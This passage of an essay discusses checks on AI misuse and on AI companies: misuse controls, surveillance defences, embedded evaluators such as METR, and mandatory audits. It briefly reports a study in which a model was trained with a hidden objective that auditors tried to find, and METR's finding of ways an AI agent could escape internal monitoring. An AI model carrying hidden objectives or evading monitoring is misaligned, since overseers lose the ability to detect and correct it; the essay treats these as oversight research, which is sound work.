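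| Secret loyalties | Independent experts inspect the model, its training data and the code. Security rules bind senior executives too | Inspectors need access that companies may not want to give |
| Exclusive access | Developers share capabilities with several independent groups and disclose how they use their computing power | More people could misuse the same capabilities |

Any system of misuse controls involves a serious conflict over access. Restricting a dangerous capability to a few approved users makes an epidemic less likely but gives those users an advantage over everyone else. Sharing it with rival institutions, such as a legislature's own experts and a second company, is safer than giving it to one agency or publishing it. Sharing would suit hacking and strategic planning better than pathogen design, because the legislature's experts don't need to know how to make a virus to resist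 a coup.

Refusals would also do less to stop an elected incumbent than to stop a general planning a coup. A model could recognise a request for a plan to occupy parliament. But in 2011 Hungary's government lowered the retirement age for judges, which forced many of them out, and a request to draft that clause would look like an ordinary change to pension law. Only someone who followed the whole series of changes could judge their combined effect, which is a job for courts and opposition parties.

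### Tools for resisting surveillance

Barez and colleagues start from surveillance that already exists, including in democracies. Their examples include live facial recognition at protests in London and SyRI, a Dutch system that secretly scored people for the risk of welfare fraud. They want machine learning researchers to work on three kinds of defence:

- *Privacy protection.* One method, differential privacy, adds random errors to data or to a model's training so that the results reveal very little about any one person.
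- *Explanations of a model's decisions* that a court can check, for example to find out whether it relied on ethnicity.
- *Tools for citizens*, such as software that alters a photograph so that facial recognition fails.

Barez and colleagues discuss the objection that the real obstacle is policy, and reply that laws are hard to enforce when no one can verify what a system does. The SyRI case offers some support for both sides. A Dutch court stopped the system in February 2020 because the government had disclosed too little for anyone to check how it worked. The court needed no new technology to do this, and better methods of explanation would have mattered only if the government had been willing to use them or a judge had ordered it to.

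Differential privacy has the same limitation. A health ministry that wants statistics can add random errors and lose little, but a security service looking for one dissident has no reason to add them. Tools for citizens are the most useful of the three against a hostile government because they don't depend on its cooperation. They also help burglars, and Barez and colleagues concede that they could start an arms race that leads to heavier surveillance. Low-tech methods sometimes work too. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes how Chinese protesters held up blank placards in November 2022 to express dissent without using any forbidden words. The government lifted most of its Covid restrictions within weeks, though it was also under economic pressure. The police reportedly traced some protesters through their phones.

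### Who checks the companies

A company that refuses to help a government spy on its citizens still reads some of its own users' conversations and decides whom to exclude. It also controls the models that a plotter inside the company would need. Amodei writes in his essay that the public should carefully watch AI companies, including his own.

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators look more closely at their work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works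 within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

This kind of access can make a large difference. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that a search for secret loyalties would need at least the sort of access METR now has.

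METR has also criticised its hosts. In October 2026 it reported several ways an AI agent could escape OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring. It judged Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." But in METR's November assessment of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's conclusions without being able to check them.

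Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot send them away. The AI companies' assessors are there by agreement, and a company that disliked their reports could decline to renew that agreement. These assessments have also concentrated on the models. None of the three reviews covered whether a company's own executives could train a secret loyalty into a model or quietly use its computing power for themselves, which Davidson and colleagues would want checked.

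Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes the state's new law as the first to do so. Developers can't cancel the audit because the last one went badly, and the requirement also covers companies that would never have invited METR. However, a yearly audit may examine models that the company has already replaced, whereas embedded staff can follow a problem as it develops.

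A legal duty does not by itself make auditors independent. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that turned out to be false. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors and limiting what else they could sell to the companies they audit. AI auditors need similar rules, because the few people with the right skills often hope to work for the developers, or already have. An audit also needs a demanding standard. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own safety plan, a company that follows a weak plan will pass.

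Governments could supply the examiners, as the SAFE AI Act would. These examiners would not depend on a company's goodwill, but they would work for an executive that has already punished one developer for disagreeing with it. It would be safer if they also reported to the legislature and the opposition had a right to see all their findings. They could then also examine the government's own use of AI, including the systems that the companies cannot see.
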